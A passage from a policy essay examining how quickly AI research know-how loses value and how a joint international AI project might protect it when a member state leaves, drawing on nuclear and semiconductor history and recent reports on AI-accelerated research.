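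Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2015, forty years after he left the Netherlands, an international agreement still let Iran run about 5,000 machines derived from one of the designs he had taken. Urenco had long since replaced that design with much more productive ones. The old design had no commercial value, but it was good enough for a government that wanted enriched uranium and didn't mind the cost.

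### Chip engineers and Taiwan's generation rule

Semiconductor manufacturing is a better comparison for a field in which every competitor keeps improving. Liang Mong-song, a senior research director at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, left in 2009 and joined its Korean rival Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued, and in August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, having started several months before TSMC's comparable process was ready.

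TSMC blamed Liang for Samsung's rapid progress, but it is impossible to say how much he contributed, because Samsung had thousands of engineers of its own. The recipes he knew when he left were also several generations old by 2015. If he made a large difference, it was probably through his judgement about which approaches would work, which would support the view that experience stays useful for longer than knowledge of particular methods. Samsung's lead was brief, as TSMC moved ahead again in 2018 with its 7-nanometre process.

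Liang then joined SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in 2017. SMIC was producing 14-nanometre chips by the end of 2019, about four years after TSMC's equivalent. In 2022 analysts took apart a 7-nanometre SMIC chip. It had been on sale since 2021, about three years after TSMC began making such chips. SMIC had narrowed the gap, but it also had state money and imported machinery, so Liang's knowledge can explain only part of this progress.

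To protect chipmaking know-how, Taiwan's government requires chipmakers to keep their most advanced production at home, with overseas plants a set number of generations behind. Officials used to describe the gap as one generation, but in late 2025 they began to describe it as two. TSMC started mass production at 5 nanometres in 2020, at 3 in late 2022 and at 2 in late 2025, so two generations of protection is about five years.

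The rule reflects more than shelf life, because Taiwan also wants to keep jobs and to stay so important to the world economy that other countries will defend it. TSMC also gives away much less by building a foreign plant than a project does when a member leaves, because TSMC still owns the plant and decides who works there. But the principle could apply to a joint AI project, which might share its methods with every member after a delay. The delay would have to be much shorter than five years, because outsiders probably learn most ordinary improvements in AI within three to six months.

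### How far the comparison with AI goes

Nuclear know-how stayed useful for decades, mainly because a bomb design that works will always work. But it lost some of its bargaining value as other countries advanced. In July 1942, Sir John Anderson, the British minister responsible for atomic research, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and would soon give it nothing to bargain with. Gowing describes the Nagasaki bomb as already obsolescent while Britain was building its own version. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb the month after the first British atomic test, and Britain did not resume full nuclear cooperation with the Americans until 1958, after it had tested hydrogen bombs as well.

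A state that leaves an AI project in order to lead the field, commercially or militarily, is in the position Anderson described. Its know-how would probably lose value faster than Liang's did, because chip generations are two or three years apart, while AI methods improve several-fold in a single year.

Dangerous AI capabilities look more like nuclear weapons. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after better models exist. A model that can help with cyberattacks becomes somewhat less dangerous, because defenders can use the better models.

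But AI differs from nuclear weapons in how a country reaches the threshold. A country without inherited nuclear knowledge could not simply wait for the price to fall, because plutonium and enriched uranium did not get ten times cheaper every year and governments kept the best methods secret. In AI, the compute needed to match a known capability falls by perhaps 10x to 20x a year, largely through methods and models that outsiders can use. A departing member would reach a dangerous capability sooner than a country that had never joined, but probably only by months, whereas Soviet help probably saved China years. If governments classified AI research as strictly as they did nuclear research, public methods would improve more slowly and the nuclear cases would become a better guide.

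AI also depends less on new factories than nuclear weapons did. Britain and China could not test a bomb until they had made the material for it, however much their designers knew. A state without enough chips would have a similar problem, but unlike Britain and China, it might be able to rent what it lacked, and it could download an open-weight model with most of the work already done.

Hands-on skill may also be less valuable than the nuclear cases suggest. Dennis describes how early users of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, depended on the one technician in each laboratory who could get it to work. Now laboratories buy a machine that does it. AI developers have already built some of their experience into public training software, which makes a departing team's skill less rare. However, skill still matters a lot at the frontier. When the United States opened a second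 weapons laboratory in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but they tried to build something completely different from the existing bombs, and their first two tests failed. A state that leaves an AI project to compete at the frontier would also be trying to go beyond an inherited design, which takes experience as well as documents.

The largest weakness of this evidence is how the cases were chosen. Britain, China and Pakistan are famous because they succeeded. A state that left a project and then gave up would have produced few records, and historians would have had little reason to look for them. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, gives some idea of the missing cases. It opened in 1956 as a shared laboratory for socialist countries. The Soviet Union paid half of its costs and China a fifth, and under its rules every member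 would receive the results. Shen and Xia credit it with training many of the physicists behind China's bomb. But of the eleven members other than the Soviet Union, only China and, in 2006, North Korea tested a bomb. Most of the others never tried to build one, and Moscow would hardly have let its allies in Eastern Europe do so.

Iraq and Libya tried to build nuclear weapons and failed. Mackenzie and Spinardi write that Iraq bought equipment abroad with considerable success, but by its defeat in 1991 it had still not worked out how to produce fissile material or design a weapon. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete production system, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it. Both countries had money and access to designs or equipment. Neither had belonged to a joint weapons project, though, so a departing member with trained staff would have started from a better position.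 A table with only Britain and China would suggest that a departing member always succeeds within about six years, and there are too few recorded failures to say how wrong that is.

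## What changes when AI systems do much of the research?

The British scientists who left Los Alamos took home most of the knowledge and skills that had made them useful there. But a researcher who leaves an AI project today leaves behind AI systems that were doing part of the work.

When AI systems speed up research, better methods arrive sooner, so any fixed recipe goes out of date sooner. Each month of head start also contains more progress, which makes a departing member's knowledge worth more on the day the member leaves. But outsiders have AI agents too, and if those agents can easily rediscover a missing method, secrecy offers less protection against anyone with good agents and enough compute to run experiments.

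### How much of the research AI systems do

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given different accounts. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these figures, and people still supervised the work, so the steep rise is more believable than the exact share.

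METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, then spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speed-up ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4x when it included other developers' models. A summary of the study, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), gives two possible reasons for the lower figure: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

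Outsiders can't check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so Anthropic apparently thinks a competitor would benefit just from knowing what is slowing Anthropic's research. But redacting a document takes little effort, so the redactions don't show that the benefit would be large.

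Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses this term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. AI could be a major factor in this sense without making progress any faster than before. The October report is better evidence because it includes measurements, while a chief executive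 has reasons to sound optimistic.

If METR is right about Anthropic, its methods must be improving more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Capability depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and METR is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration. Efficiency would therefore have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving efficiency takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, researchers would have to work roughly four to nine times as fast (the square of a speed-up of two to three). Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12x, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

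### What faster research does to a head start

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency normally improves 3x a year and outsiders are six months behind the project. The head-start formula then gives a departing member a 1.7x advantage. If progress becomes 2.5 times as fast, the low end of Cotra's range, the yearly gain rises from 3x to 3^2.5, or about 16x, so a year-old recipe would need about 16 times as much compute as the latest one. The effect on the head start depends on whether outsiders stay six months behind.

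| What happens | Head start at exit | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 1.7x | 6 months |
| Everyone discovers and copies methods 2.5 times as fast | 1.7x | 2.4 months |
| Research speeds up, but outsiders still learn everything six months late | 3.9x | 6 months |
| Research speeds up, and agents cut the public lag to one month | 1.3x | 1 month |
| Only the project speeds up, for a year before the exit, and outsiders learn nothing from it | 9x | 2 years |

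These cases are illustrations, and they assume, as before, that the leaver makes no progress of its own. If automation stays inside the project, it makes secrets more valuable, but if it spreads, it makes them less valuable. The last case is extreme because the project would have to hide its models as well as its methods for a year. But even a much weaker version would make an exit more damaging to the project than recent public lags suggest.

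For a member with a fixed goal, faster public research reduces the value of a secret it already has. In the earlier example of a leaver with $20 million, a 3x lead in methods saved about nine months. If public methods improved 2.5 times as fast from then on, the same lead would save only about four months, because the outsider's costs would fall faster.

### Can agents find the missing method?

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), an early test, turned past records from the volunteers' contest to train small models quickly into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the training program behind one record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Some versions also provided a hint in the form of pseudocode, a description or something like a short research paper. The best reasoning models of the time struggled even with detailed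 hints. On that evidence, a departing member's knowledge would have been safe from competitors' agents in mid-2025.

Agents have since become much better at related tasks. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates were about 20% in 2024 and that AI systems had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. However, an outsider looking for a project's secret has neither the code nor the data, so CORE-Bench is mostly evidence that agents can now do the routine part of the search.

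Research judgement matters more when there is nothing to copy. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Those results are eight months old, and newer models are probably better. But according to Bot Mutiny, METR's study found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers did see "signs of life".

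AI agents can make secrecy less valuable even if they aren't brilliant, because they can try many ideas at once. The team in the earlier example needed 16.5 months on average to find the one idea in ten that worked. With enough agents and chips, it could test all ten in parallel and find the one that works in three months, so secrecy would delay it by three months instead of 16.5. This would take less than twice the compute, since testing one at a time takes 5.5 tests on average.

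This works only if the tests take little time and compute and the right idea is on the team's list. The speedrun suits agents unusually well because each run takes minutes and produces one clear number. An idea that helps only in very large training runs is much harder to find this way, because ten agents would need ten large runs. Research in which each step depends on the last is also hard to divide. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers might be held back by the difficulty of splitting up their work and combining the results.

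AI agents will therefore probably shorten the public lag most for small tricks that can be tested on small models, which are also the easiest methods for people to rediscover. They will probably shorten it least for ideas that depend on scale and lessons from the largest runs. In every case, a competitor without much compute will gain less from the agents.

### Fewer people may know the secrets

Automation could also reduce how much a departing member's staff know in the first place. The best-known attempt to quantify this is *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario of how AI might develop. It measures the security of a company's algorithmic secrets by how well the company protects the most useful 10 KB of information from the past month, about 1,600 words of plain text or code. An attacker succeeds by getting a tenth of that, roughly one long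 paragraph. The company reaches the highest security level if it has a 95% chance of stopping a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Dean assumes that about 1,000 employees of the leading American company had broad access to such secrets in 2024 and that the number would reach about 2,000 through 2026. In the scenario, access then falls to 200 people in 2027 and to around 100 by the end of that year. The company can make these cuts because AI systems do a growing share of the research, and it wants to make them because China has stolen one of its models. Dean thinks the 200 would probably still include at least one spy or coerced employee. All these numbers are assumptions. Dean consulted security professionals on some of the related questions, but nobody can check the 2027 cuts yet.

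A joint project that made the same cuts would still have a problem when a member left. If nine member states shared the 200 places equally, each would have about 22 people who knew the latest methods. With 100 places, each would have about 11, still more than the five to ten people OpenAI's Alex Paino thought could retrain GPT-4. The cuts would fully protect the project only if some members had no one in the group.

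The one-month window is also poorly suited to a member state's departure. A method like the Chinchilla correction, if discovered two years earlier and still secret, would fall outside the window but could be the most valuable thing the departing state took with it. The window makes sense if most secrets go out of date within weeks, as they might in a scenario where AI eventually makes research a thousand times as fast.

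Cutting human access also moves much of the knowledge into the AI systems. An agent that has worked for every team may have read documents from every compartment, and a model trained on the project's code and notes could explain methods that most staff never saw. The project would have to control what its agents tell people as carefully as it controls which documents people can open.

### When insiders pull ahead

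Buck Shlegeris, who estimated that an insider's information gives about 2.5 months of foresight, expects that advantage to shrink at first and perhaps grow much larger later. Competition currently makes companies release models quickly, but a company that pulled clearly ahead because AI sped up its research would have less reason to release anything. Shlegeris thinks companies might then delay model releases, and gossip between companies might stop. Companies may also sell finished applications that reveal less about the underlying model.

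Even if the delay stayed at 2.5 months, it would represent more progress. If the figure also applies to building models, the advantage would rise from about 1.3x in compute, with progress at 3x a year, to 1.8x with progress 2.5 times as fast. Shlegeris also mentions forces in the other direction, such as employees' demands for openness and a California law that requires regular reports on the risks of models used inside companies.

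There are signs that the later phase has begun, at least at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the acceleration is clear only when the data include internal models. From public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. He also says that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, which suggests that even well-informed outsiders were out of date on an important fact about the industry.

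A joint project might reach this phase sooner if it merged the leading companies, because it would have fewer competitors forcing it to release its models. A member that left before the project pulled ahead would take home little that outsiders didn't already know or couldn't soon find out. One that left afterwards would take more exclusive knowledge but also give up more by leaving.

### What a departing member loses with the models

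If Cotra is right about the tenfold speed-up, a researcher who goes home without the project's AI systems needs ten days to do what used to take one. Losing those systems can soon set the departing member back more than its remembered methods put it ahead. Suppose the departing member has a 1.7x head start and its methods improve at the old rate of 3x a year. Another country has none of the project's secret methods, but it has the project's AI systems and enough compute to improve its own methods 2.5 times as fast. It would overtake the departing member after four months, or after ten months if the head start were 3.9x.

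In practice, a departing member would keep some of the speed-up, because it could buy access to public models or download open-weight ones. If these models let it improve its methods 1.5 times as fast as before, the other country would take six months to overtake the smaller head start and 15 months to overtake the larger one. How much older models help is uncertain. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so models only half a year old may be far less useful for leading research. But part of that rise may have come from people learning to delegate, a skill the departing member's researchers would keep.

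A shortage of compute could set the leaver back even more, because agents need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies use their systems with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. The figure is rough, and a government could afford much more compute than an ordinary user. But if the leaver could use only a tenth of its competitors' compute, that disadvantage would outweigh a 3.9x head start from the first day.

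A member that leaves with a copy of the models is in a very different position, because it would keep the research assistance, the ability to distil smaller models and any methods the models could explain. In AI 2027, China stays about six months behind even though American companies guard their methods poorly, and narrows the gap significantly only by stealing a model's weights. This is another of the scenario's assumptions, but it is consistent with the calculation above.

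Weights are easier to guard than ideas because they are so much larger. Dean compares 2 TB for a frontier model with 1 KB for a damaging leak of secrets. (He puts the ratio at about a million, but his figures give two billion.) A project can limit the speed of its data centres' outside connections so that copying a model out takes months. This limit doesn't help if the departing member hosts the data centre. Kill switches and divided weights would matter most in that case.

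A stolen copy goes out of date too. The project would keep training better models, and if six months makes as much difference as Anthropic's figures suggest, the copy would soon be a much weaker researcher than its successors. But unlike remembered methods, the copy can do research itself, so a leaver with enough chips could use it to improve its own methods and train a replacement.

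## How much is it worth spending to protect know-how, and for how long?

Compartments hinder a project every day, even if no member ever leaves. Whether they are worth having depends partly on how much they slow research, which nobody has measured well.

### What each level of protection demands

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for algorithmic insights. Each level adds to the one below and aims to stop a stronger adversary. The last column follows Dr. Chen, the researcher who needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different data.

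| Level | Meant to stop | What changes for researchers | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary office security | She opens the training team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Her manager asks for a summary |
| 3 | Organised crime and disloyal staff | Formal compartments, separate secrecy agreements, no personal devices | Someone with access writes a summary, and the system logs the transfer |
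| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | Limits on travel, publication and remote work | Two people must approve the summary, and her copy is traceable |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated buildings, no remote work, perhaps housing on site | Administrators who can't see technical content pass on her request, and the summary arrives by hand |

The first two levels are cheap, and many frontier developers may already have reached them. Level 3 causes noticeable friction, though defence contractors already work in much the same way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 4 and 5 to reshape how an organization works. At level 5, for example, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, a serious handicap in a field where researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The buildings and staff vetting can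 take years to arrange, so a project has to start on them before a member threatens to leave. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes an effort to write a standard for the highest level, presents keeping researchers productive as part of the challenge.

A joint project could not adopt level 5 as written. Level 5 limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country and rules out routine sharing with foreign governments, so every member but one would lose access. The members would need a common vetting system they all trusted.

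The levels also measure resistance to thieves, but a departing state may already have people in every compartment. If departures are the main worry, a simple need-to-know rule that takes nationality into account might help more than a far more expensive building.

### How much compartments slow research

The RAND study gives no figure for the slowdown. Its experts broadly agreed that strict security is expensive and that strong adversaries make it necessary, but disagreed about whether the benefits justify the cost.

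The most familiar number comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argues that the United States would be better off moving at 90% of its current speed with its secrets intact than at full speed with everything stolen. The 10% slowdown is illustrative, and his argument fits theft better than an exit. A spy who stays in place can keep stealing new methods, so the lead never recovers, whereas a departing member takes only what it knows when it leaves. A 10% slowdown could therefore be worth accepting to prevent continuing theft but not to protect against a departure.

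*Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter of a guide for officials who classify American nuclear information, cites an estimate that security accounts for up to half the cost of a classified development project. The share would probably be lower in AI, because compartmentalizing information doesn't make chips or electricity much more expensive. According to the guide, nobody has properly quantified the indirect costs, such as repeating work that another team has already done in secret.

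The guide is clearer about how secrecy harms research. Researchers miss useful ideas from neighbouring fields, errors survive because fewer people can check the work, and good scientists prefer jobs where they can publish. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American wartime atomic bomb programme, admitted in 1946 that scientists would do better work if they knew more, but thought security mattered more. His programme succeeded despite strict limits on sharing information between groups. According to the guide, it had recruited most of the leading experts, so information could still flow between the people best able to use it. A joint AI project that merged the leading companies might have the same advantage.

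A panel of scientists advising the Pentagon was more pessimistic. Its report, Defense Science Board (1970), concluded that restricting research to specially approved people was more likely than not to seriously impede difficult programmes. It also credited the release of wartime research in 1946 with greatly increasing America's lead in computing and microwave electronics. The claim about the 1946 release is an informed opinion, since nobody can know how those industries would have developed if the research had stayed secret.

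Secrecy can occasionally help research. *Secret Innovation* uses a formal model of government research in which managers reject risky ideas for fear of political embarrassment. A secret team can test such an idea first and gather evidence that it works. A project answerable to several governments might well have this problem, but solving it would take one or two secret teams, without having to separate all the teams from each other.

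Compartmentalizing research evidently doesn't rule out breakthroughs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI's staff could discuss o1 during its development only with colleagues who also had access to the project. OpenAI still produced the first reasoning model, though perhaps later than it would have otherwise. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the company sped up its security changes after DeepSeek released a competing model, so it apparently thought the added security was worth the extra friction.

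### A break-even calculation

Without a measured slowdown, a project can still work out how large a slowdown it should accept. In months of progress:

yearly cost = 12 × slowdown

yearly benefit = P × S × H × W

P is the chance that a member leaves in a given year, H is the head start in months that it would have without the compartments, and S is the share of that head start that the compartments prevent. W is the number of months of its own progress that the project would give up to deny the leaver one month. All the inputs below are invented.

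Compartments that slow work by 10% lose 1.2 months of progress a year. Suppose the chance of exit is 10%, the head start is four months, the compartments prevent half of it, and the weight is 1. The benefit is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 × 1, or 0.2 months, which is a sixth of the loss. If the chance of exit is 30% and the head start is twelve months, the benefit rises to 1.8 months, which is more than the loss, so the compartments are worth having.

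The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, for costs and benefits to be equal.

| Input | Low-risk case | Breaks even at | High-risk case | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of exit | 10% | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of head start prevented | One half | Impossible | One half | One third |
| Head start | 4 months | 24 months | 12 months | 8 months |
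| Weight | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Slowdown | 10% | 1.7% | 10% | 15% |

In the low-risk case, even perfect compartments would not justify a 10% slowdown. The formula multiplies its inputs, so the one with the widest plausible range matters most, and that is probably the weight. The public lag for most know-how is roughly a few weeks to a year. But the weight might be 0.1 for a friendly state that wants better public services and 10 for a hostile one that wants a cyberweapon, a hundredfold difference. Research on algorithmic progress can't determine the weight, because it depends on what the partners fear from one another.

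The slowdown is the next most uncertain input, and the project has more control over it. A need-to-know rule that slows the project by 1% would be worthwhile even in the low-risk case if it prevented half the head start. Level 4 or 5 would be justified only if the danger were much greater.

If nine members each have an independent 2% chance of leaving each year, the chance that at least one leaves in a given year is about 17%. In the high-risk case, where that combined chance is 30% a year, the project would have an 83% chance of losing at least one member within five years, so this case describes a partnership already in trouble.

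The formula leaves out theft and staff poaching, which compartments also make harder. A project that needs compartments for those reasons anyway should weigh only the extra cost of drawing them along national lines against the risk of exit. The formula also measures a head start only by its size on the day of exit. A longer public lag also makes the head start last longer, so the high-risk case is somewhat stronger than the table suggests.

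### Protection that depends on shelf life

A project can choose different slowdowns for different kinds of know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest tighter boundaries around techniques with an unusually long shelf life, and the same reasoning supports looser rules for everything else. The table gives one possible arrangement for a joint project. The periods are judgements based on the public lags estimated earlier.

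| Know-how | Who may see it | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Code tuned for one chip, settings for one run | Everyone who can use it | No restriction |
| Ordinary improvements in methods | Everyone except staff who are about to leave | No restriction for those who stay |
| A major idea that the project hasn't released | A small named group | On release, or after a year unless a panel renews it |
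| Data recipes and records of failed experiments | The teams that work with them | At a yearly review, if outsiders have caught up |

**Guarding only unreleased breakthroughs** is attractive because few people need the details. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a company need to know how to implement a given breakthrough. Suppose a compartment around one such team slows the whole project by 0.5% and prevents a third of a leaver's head start. In the low-risk case, it delays the project by 0.06 months a year and saves 0.13 months, about twice as much. A small group also leaks less. *Security Classification of Information*, another part of the nuclear guide, estimates that the chance of a deliberate leak rises in proportion to the number of people who know a secret, and that the chance of a leak through careless talk between colleagues may rise with the square of that number. The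 Defense Science Board thought the Pentagon could cut the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90% and guard the rest more rigorously.

Release is a natural point to relax the rules, since rivals then know that the idea works. But the project might keep the finer details restricted for longer, since AlphaFold 2 took months to copy.

**Restrictions that expire** prevent old secrets from piling up. When a restriction expires, the document opens to all the project's members, who could still keep it from the rest of the world. The Defense Science Board proposed that technical documents should lose their protection automatically after one to five years, with extensions only on clear evidence. It guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, but advised against relying on vital information staying secret for more than one year. Vannevar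 Bush, who had directed American wartime research, took the opposite view, pointing out that the United States had kept its work on detecting submarines secret for years.

At least one restriction on AI know-how has outlived its purpose. Anthropic's Dario Amodei once wrote a document arguing that progress depended mainly on large amounts of compute and data, and showed it to only a few people. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he still hadn't published it, although he didn't think anyone would learn anything new from it. Keeping one old document private does very little harm, but a project that did the same with thousands would slow its own staff to protect common knowledge.

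Automatic expiry has worked less well than its supporters hoped. A 1961 American order declassified some documents after 12 years, and a later one made six years the general rule. Programme managers exempted their material, partly because they lacked people competent to judge what still needed protection. In 1982 the government dropped the fixed limits. Managers in an AI project would also be tempted to exempt their material, so the project might limit how many exemptions each team can have. It should be more willing to renew restrictions on its few most valuable ideas, because it can lift a restriction later but can't undo a release.

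**Cooling-off periods** are probably the best value of these policies. RAND's level 5 includes them for staff who move between compartments. Companies use non-competes to impose similar periods after staff leave, but a joint project would have little power over people who had already gone home, so its cooling-off period would have to come before the exit. The founding treaty could require a member to give notice before leaving, as the North Atlantic Treaty does, and that member's staff would see no new research during the notice period.

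If the notice period is as long as the public lag, outsiders will have learned most of what a departing member knows by the time it leaves. Suppose the notice period is four months, and losing access to the departing member's staff slows the project by 10% during it. The project then loses 0.4 months of progress if a member leaves. At a 10% yearly chance of exit, the expected loss is 0.04 months a year, a thirtieth of the loss from permanent compartments with the same slowdown. Four months would be long enough for outsiders to learn most ordinary improvements, but a major hidden idea might take them a year.

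However, a government can break the rule. It might plan its exit in secret, collect as much know-how as it can and leave without notice, particularly if it expects to lose access as soon as it announces its exit. The project could cut off a member it suspects of planning to leave, but that might provoke the departure. Notice periods are therefore most useful in orderly exits, and the project would still need to protect its few most valuable ideas permanently in case a member leaves suddenly.

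**Freely sharing engineering know-how that soon goes out of date** avoids much of the remaining friction. Code tuned for a particular chip is useful to many teams but loses most of its value when the hardware changes. The Defense Science Board recommended nearly the opposite policy of keeping research open but blueprints and special manufacturing techniques secret. It reasoned that competent foreigners would rediscover scientific results anyway, but that production techniques were harder to reproduce.

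The same reasoning gives different answers for different kinds of AI engineering. Outsiders can see how fast a chip should run and keep improving their own code until it is nearly as good. They are much less likely to reconstruct a data recipe or learn which large experiments failed. That knowledge resembles the Board's manufacturing techniques, so a project should be slower to share it. The project should also be more careful with chip code if the member most likely to leave already owns a large stock of the same chips, because the code will stay useful to that member for years.

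### Can anyone tell which insights will last?

Graded protection depends on predicting how long know-how will stay worth protecting, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone can. *Security Classification of Information* says it is very hard to estimate when an adversary will discover a technical secret independently, so officials usually set no expiry date for such information and review it periodically instead. AI researchers have also misjudged their own work. RLHF's developers published the method years before its main use became clear, and OpenAI reportedly did not realise that its work on reasoning was still secret.

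But the predictions only have to be better than chance to be useful. Suppose a project has 100 new insights in a year, five of which will stay valuable for a long time, and a panel chooses 20 to guard. A random choice would protect one of the five on average. A panel that picked three of them would protect most of the lasting value while leaving 80% of the insights open.

The project can also measure whether a method saves more compute as training runs get larger, which is a useful sign of its importance. A method that saves 1.2x in a small run, 1.5x in one ten times as large and 2x in the next size up may be a scale-dependent improvement, which competitors with small budgets could easily overlook. Few methods will show such a clear pattern, and this test would miss ideas like RLHF whose value doesn't appear as a saving in compute. It is still better evidence than a manager's impression that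 a method is important.

The objection about combining small insights is harder to answer. A team's model size and the amount of its training text each look routine, but together they nearly reveal the Chinchilla correction. A list of 100 open facts contains 4,950 possible pairs, and no committee could check them all, let alone the larger combinations. A departing state is also unusually well placed to combine facts, since it can bring together staff from many teams.

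A project could test for this directly by giving a few researchers, or AI agents, only the material that one member's staff are allowed to read and asking them to reconstruct a guarded method. If they succeeded, the compartment would be protecting little, and the project should either restrict more of the surrounding material or stop paying for the compartment. Agents make this test much cheaper than it would have been a few years ago. A failed attempt would be only weak reassurance, because the member's staff also remember undocumented conversations and would have much longer to work on the problem.

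### Obsolescence as a reason to stay

Fast progress may discourage members from leaving, because a departing state takes home knowledge that soon goes out of date and loses access to new knowledge as it is developed. The Defense Science Board made the same point about weapons research when it wrote that a lead is transitory "unless each advance is followed by another".

The head-start model gives a rough estimate of how much of its advantage a member keeps if it leaves. If outsiders are four months behind the project, a member that stays for the next five years remains four months ahead of them. If it leaves and makes no progress of its own, its lead shrinks steadily and disappears after four months. Over the five years, it gets only about 3% of the total advantage it would have had by staying. If outsiders are twelve months behind instead, it gets 10%. A departing member also loses access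 to the project's AI systems, which may be worth more to its researchers than the methods they remember.

On this argument, short shelf lives protect a project by reducing the value of what a departing member takes and by giving members a reason to stay. Compartments weaken that reason, because a member that sees only half the project's research loses access to only half as much by leaving. It may also resent being treated as a suspect. If compartments halve the head start a departing member gains but double the chance of exit, the expected loss from departures is unchanged, and the project's research is slower. The break-even formula treats the chance of exit as fixed, so it overstates the benefit of any restriction that makes members more likely to leave.

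However, the deterrent only works on governments that care mainly about the technology. A new government might have promised voters that it would leave, or might refuse to let foreign partners veto how it uses AI. Either could matter more to it than losing a few months of technical progress each year. A government might also leave if it believed the next breakthrough would be decisive, because it would then see little value in the years of shared research that followed.

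A state with a lot of compute risks less by leaving, because it can develop new methods itself. Aschenbrenner worries that China might be able to build larger data centres than the United States, and so could win by stealing enough to catch up. A departing member with more compute than its former partners would be in a similar position. In Forethought's draft, the obvious candidate is the United States, which would have half of the project's data centres on its territory. It would be the hardest member to deter. It would also be the hardest to keep out of any compartment, because American companies would probably employ many of the researchers.
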